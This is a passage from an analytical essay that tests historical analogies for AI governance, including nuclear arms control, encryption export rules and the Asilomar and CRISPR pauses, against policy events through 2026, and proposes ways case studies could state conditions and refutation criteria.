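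Fortune (2025) reported that the new administration had rolled back its predecessor's AI rules and that Energy Secretary Chris Wright had described the country as "at the start of a new Manhattan Project". The administration had also announced Stargate, a $500 billion investment in AI infrastructure. The government paid for the original Manhattan Project, but companies led by OpenAI and SoftBank were to fund Stargate.

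US nuclear policy reversed in a similar way. The Singapore school of international studies RSIS (2023) notes that the US government reserved nuclear technology almost entirely for military use in the 1940s. It relaxed this policy in the 1950s, although the physics had not changed, because it realised that continued limits on commercial and private uses would leave the country behind. A study of American policy that ended in 1950 would have drawn a lesson about state control that the next decade contradicted.

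Politics explains the decline in support for declarations on military AI better than the technology does. But politics does not explain who paid for frontier AI, since companies outspent the American government under presidents of both parties. The talks on autonomous weapons were also deadlocked under three American presidents, and China declined to endorse the REAIM blueprint before Trump returned to office. The June order against Anthropic, the most intrusive American measure of the period, is also not what one would expect from a government simply hostile to regulation.

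DeepSeek released R1 in the same month that Trump took office, so some of the change in American policy may reflect a new fear of Chinese competition that any president would have felt. Rivals can also cooperate when relations are poor. Röhrlich points out that states founded the IAEA during a tense phase of the Cold War.

### It is too early

States approved the IAEA's statute in October 1956 and set up the agency in July 1957, but they did not sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1968, 23 years after Hiroshima. By that standard, 2026 may be too early to judge AI governance, though the wait can vary considerably between technologies.

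| Starting point | Result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Berg's letter on genetic engineering, 1974 | US government guidelines, 1976 | 23 months |
| Grand Canyon air collision, 1956 | Law creating the FAA, 1958 | 26 months |
| First UN expert group on cyber security, 2004 | Eleven voluntary norms, 2015 | 11 years |
| Hiroshima, 1945 | IAEA, 1957 | 12 years |
| Hiroshima, 1945 | First treaty limiting nuclear tests, 1963 | 18 years |
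| Publication of the internet's basic protocols, 1974 | US government hands the main network to private firms, 1995 | 21 years |
| Hiroshima, 1945 | Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 23 years |

The two quick results were domestic. The National Institutes of Health could make its guidelines a condition of grants, and Congress could pass a law. Agreements between rival states took at least eleven years. The argument for allowing more time is therefore stronger for arms control and military norms than for domestic safety rules.

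The comparison with nuclear governance also depends on the starting date chosen for AI. Counting from the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, AI governance is about where nuclear governance was in 1949. Counting from AlphaGo's victory in March 2016, it has reached 1956. An observer in 1949 would have known that the Baruch Plan had failed and the Soviet Union had a bomb. They would have been right that states would not accept strong international control, but could easily have failed to foresee the inspections and the treaty that followed. An observer in late 1956 would have known that the IAEA was coming. Nobody can say which date is the right equivalent, and the right starting point may be an AI disaster comparable to Hiroshima, which has not happened.

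The nuclear agreements depended on specific conditions as well as time. Boudreaux and colleagues thought the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other. Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, similarly argued that states act together only after they agree that a threat is credible and what it is. He thought that credible paths by which AI could destroy the world had not yet been established. On this view, states lack a shared belief about the danger of AI, and waiting without one would achieve nothing.

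There is also a practical objection. Twenty-three years after the launch of ChatGPT is 2045. If AI keeps improving at anything like its recent pace, an agreement reached then might confirm a lesson long after it could have helped anyone.

### Checking the explanations against the record

Lessons about what would not work held up better than lessons about what would, which fits Hatz's view that warnings are among the best uses of history. In line with the warnings, nobody stopped armed forces from adopting AI or created a strong international agency. The hopeful lessons, on state leadership, input control, norms and collective restraint by developers, held in part at best. It is still unclear whether safety bodies will help as expected.

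This comparison makes the warnings look better than they were, though, because most ambitious proposals fail, and a pessimist who knew no history would have predicted nearly as well. A better test is whether a warning identified the right cause. Berg's warning about company scientists did, since Anthropic gave competition as its reason for dropping its promise to pause. The conditions for Ord's warning about secrecy have not arisen, since no AI company is known to have security like that of Los Alamos.

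Other warnings were wrong or remain untested. Allen and Chan thought that AI development would leave few physical traces, which would have made chip controls unworkable, but those controls later had some effect. Eric Schmidt had wanted an AI strategy modelled on Cold War space policy, but the 2025 paper he co-wrote on Mutual Assured AI Malfunction warned, in a passage that Fortune quoted, that a drive for global control "risks prompting hostile countermeasures and escalating tensions". No government has attempted such a drive, so that warning has not been tested.

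Those who think AI breaks precedent would expect failures to follow from differences that researchers had already noticed. The economic failures fit this expectation. Allen and Chan themselves saw that private funding far exceeded the government's, and Sastry and colleagues said that people could copy a trained model and that China would build its own supply chain. The diplomatic failures fit it much less well. The differences that Hatz collected from the literature include AI's speed, its lack of physical form and the disagreement about its risks, but not the possibility that the leading country would reject global rules while its rival asked for them. Researchers had paid more attention to how AI differs from the bomb than to how the governments of the 2020s might differ from those of 1946.

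One of the larger gaps in chip controls, the renting of chips abroad, came from how American officials had interpreted their own export rules, not from anything about AI itself.

Lessons about a particular mechanism mostly held up better than lessons about a whole technology. The claim that chip controls gain time held up better than the claim that chips are the new uranium. The practice of warning defenders before everyone else carried over from software flaws to AI models with some success, because it requires only that defenders can fix the problem in the time they gain. Comparisons of AI as a whole with the Manhattan Project or electricity either failed in most respects or predicted little.

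A narrow lesson can still fail. The ban on blinding lasers gave campaigners a specific method for banning a weapon before it spread, but that method did not transfer to weapons with much greater military value. Some narrow promises, such as the one between Biden and Xi to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, hold because they require little of the countries that make them.

Ding (2024), whose work Hatz reviews, studied American cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China on nuclear safety. He found that sharing complex safety technology takes close technical work and a lot of trust, because each side risks revealing secrets. This finding may soon be tested too, as Bessent said in November 2026 that he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing AI models. If Ding is right, the two countries will share general procedures long before they share the tests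 that reveal what their best models can do.

Each explanation accounts for a different part of the record. AI's dependence on private money and the ease of copying explain most of what went wrong with the lessons on government leadership and input control. Politics explains more of what happened to military norms and the American safety centre. Too little time has passed to settle the claims that remain open, but that does not explain the ones that failed. Hatz's account explains why researchers kept using nuclear history anyway, and Hatz is right that a useful study can produce a poor forecast.

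### Whether practice changed after 2017

Vermeer, a physical scientist at the think tank RAND, compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering in 2024. Allen and Chan had chosen technologies that all transformed national security. Vermeer chose his four because influential people were already proposing them as models for AI, and because they differed from one another. For example, the internet seemed to pose little danger when engineers designed it, whereas nuclear weapons were obviously dangerous from the start.

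Vermeer also looked for failures, and the most instructive was encryption. Until the 1970s, almost nobody outside government needed strong encryption. Then academics funded by the National Science Foundation invented public-key cryptography, which lets people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, tried and failed to stop the funding. In 1979 it began working openly with universities, and they agreed on how far the government could review university research.

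That agreement did not last. The government classed strong encryption products as munitions and restricted their export, while banks, shops and hospitals increasingly needed them. In 1996 the National Academies concluded that wider use of cryptography would do more good than harm, and within a few years the government had largely abandoned the restrictions. Vermeer found that determined users had obtained strong encryption anyway and that American firms had probably lost sales. Weak versions made for export also left security holes that researchers were still discovering in 2023.

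The case shows a weakness in Vermeer's definition of failure, which requires a bad result caused by a breach of existing controls. Companies that sold weakened products abroad caused harm by following the rules. A study that counts only breaches as failures would miss the possible harm from chip controls that work as intended, such as the protected market they gave Huawei.

Genetic engineering allowed a sharper comparison, because scientists called for a halt twice. The 1974 pause held, which Vermeer attributes to a small community that agreed on the risks and discussed mainly technical questions. After researchers developed CRISPR gene editing, scientists called for a halt to editing human embryos that would become babies, but in 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of the first edited babies. He had broken Chinese regulations and later received a three-year prison sentence. Other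 researchers had known about his work and had not stopped it. By then more people and more money were involved than in 1974, and the debate covered ethics as well as safety.

Vermeer concluded from this contrast that a pause on AI research was unlikely to succeed without agreement on the risks, though he allowed that a serious incident could change this. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, but Vermeer notes that even many signatories ignored it. The events of 2026 fit both parts of his claim, since companies halted some work after the break-ins but each set its own terms.

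Vermeer also tied each model of governance to the kind of AI it would suit. By 2026, frontier training met most of his conditions for the nuclear model, but governments had not agreed about the danger, as that model requires. The record therefore does not contradict his cautious support for something like an IAEA. For AI that is dangerous but easy to obtain, he preferred the example of genetic engineering and warned against the aggressive controls used on encryption. Open-weight models were moving towards this kind of AI.

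He also doubted that any country could keep a monopoly on frontier AI, and advised governments not to rely on controlling model weights. The first judgement was right but not difficult. The second fits what happened, but the evidence is weak. The US government dropped its rule on weights without ever enforcing it, partly because it wanted American models to spread.

Compared with Allen and Chan, Vermeer covered more failures, made the conditions clearer and was more modest. He ended by quoting Maas's remark that "half the lessons from history are wrong, but we don't know which half". But he attached no dates to the lessons and did not say what would refute them. Three of the four histories also centre on American policy or institutions.

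Hatz also found that several later studies compared multiple fields, and that researchers had moved from the bomb's early years to the treaties and agencies that came later. She suggested that the best comparison for AI might change faster than researchers can publish. The literature has improved since 2017, but mostly in how researchers choose and handle cases, and readers still have to work out for themselves when a lesson has failed.

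### What case studies could do differently

Researchers should record when a lesson was published, which relevant events had already happened by then, and how long the lesson needs before anyone can judge it. Sastry and colleagues argued in 2024 that governments could use chips to govern AI. The first broad chip controls were more than a year old by then, so this claim partly described existing policy. Their claim that controls would delay others but not prevent them from catching up was more useful.

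Researchers should also state the conditions each lesson depends on. If people who cited Asilomar for AI had stated that it depended on nearly everyone stopping at once and giving up little by doing so, they could have seen as early as 2017 that commercial AI research did not meet those conditions. When a lesson depends on a government's consent, researchers should say what would happen if that government changed its mind, because several of the norms in the table weakened when a government did so.

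Researchers can say what would refute a lesson in one or two sentences. Allen and Chan's claim that states can manage an arms race could become: "By 2035 the United States and China will have kept at least one limit that changed what either of them builds, deploys or uses." Readers could then tell if the claim was wrong. This version is less inspiring and leaves out much that Allen and Chan cared about, which may be why researchers seldom write this way. Those who commit to a date will also look worse than those who don't, unless readers start to penalise vagueness.

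Studying failed cases and cases outside the United States would have corrected some specific errors. The encryption case would have prepared readers for conflict between security and commercial interests over chips. The birth of gene-edited babies showed that a call for restraint can fail even in a field with a celebrated precedent for it. China has required approval before the public release of many AI services since 2023, and American history offered little preparation for a government that reviews AI companies' products but leaves the companies in private hands. Hatz's review covered only English-language work, so it cannot show whether Chinese researchers drew better lessons from their own history.

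Researchers should also recheck their premises after publication. Allen and Chan's belief that AI could be cheap and hard to detect stopped being true of frontier training within a few years. With a short note each year on whether AI was still cheap, easy to copy and mainly private, readers would have known which lessons to keep. Arguments about chips now need the same check, because they depend on training continuing to need huge numbers of chips and on few companies being able to make them.

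Even with these practices, researchers might not have predicted that the country leading in AI would refuse international control while its rival called for it. But when this happened, the practices would have made it easier to see which lessons depended on the opposite assumption.

### Limits of the comparison

The six verdicts are not independent. The US administration that took office in January 2025 opposed global rules, which affected the verdicts on international control, military norms and autonomous weapons, and it also weakened the American safety centre. Under a different president, several verdicts might have been different. Counting how many lessons held would therefore overstate the evidence.

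AI governance, like the Baruch Plan, has happened only once, and as Ord said, history does not show what would have happened otherwise. The explanations above fit one sequence of events, and a different sequence with the same technology might have favoured other explanations. The advice on method depends on the same evidence, so the next case studies would test it better than the old ones.

Hindsight also affected the test, because someone who already knew most of the outcomes chose the six expectations and turned loose claims into precise ones. A stricter judge could say that government leadership failed, since it held on only part of one measure out of four. The deadlines are also open to dispute because they depend on which precedent seems closest. Based on the eleven years diplomats took to agree on cyber norms, the deadline for norms on military AI is 2032. Based on the 23 months between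 Berg's letter and the federal guidelines, it would have been December 2022, two months before governments adopted the first of those norms. Based on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it would be 2044.
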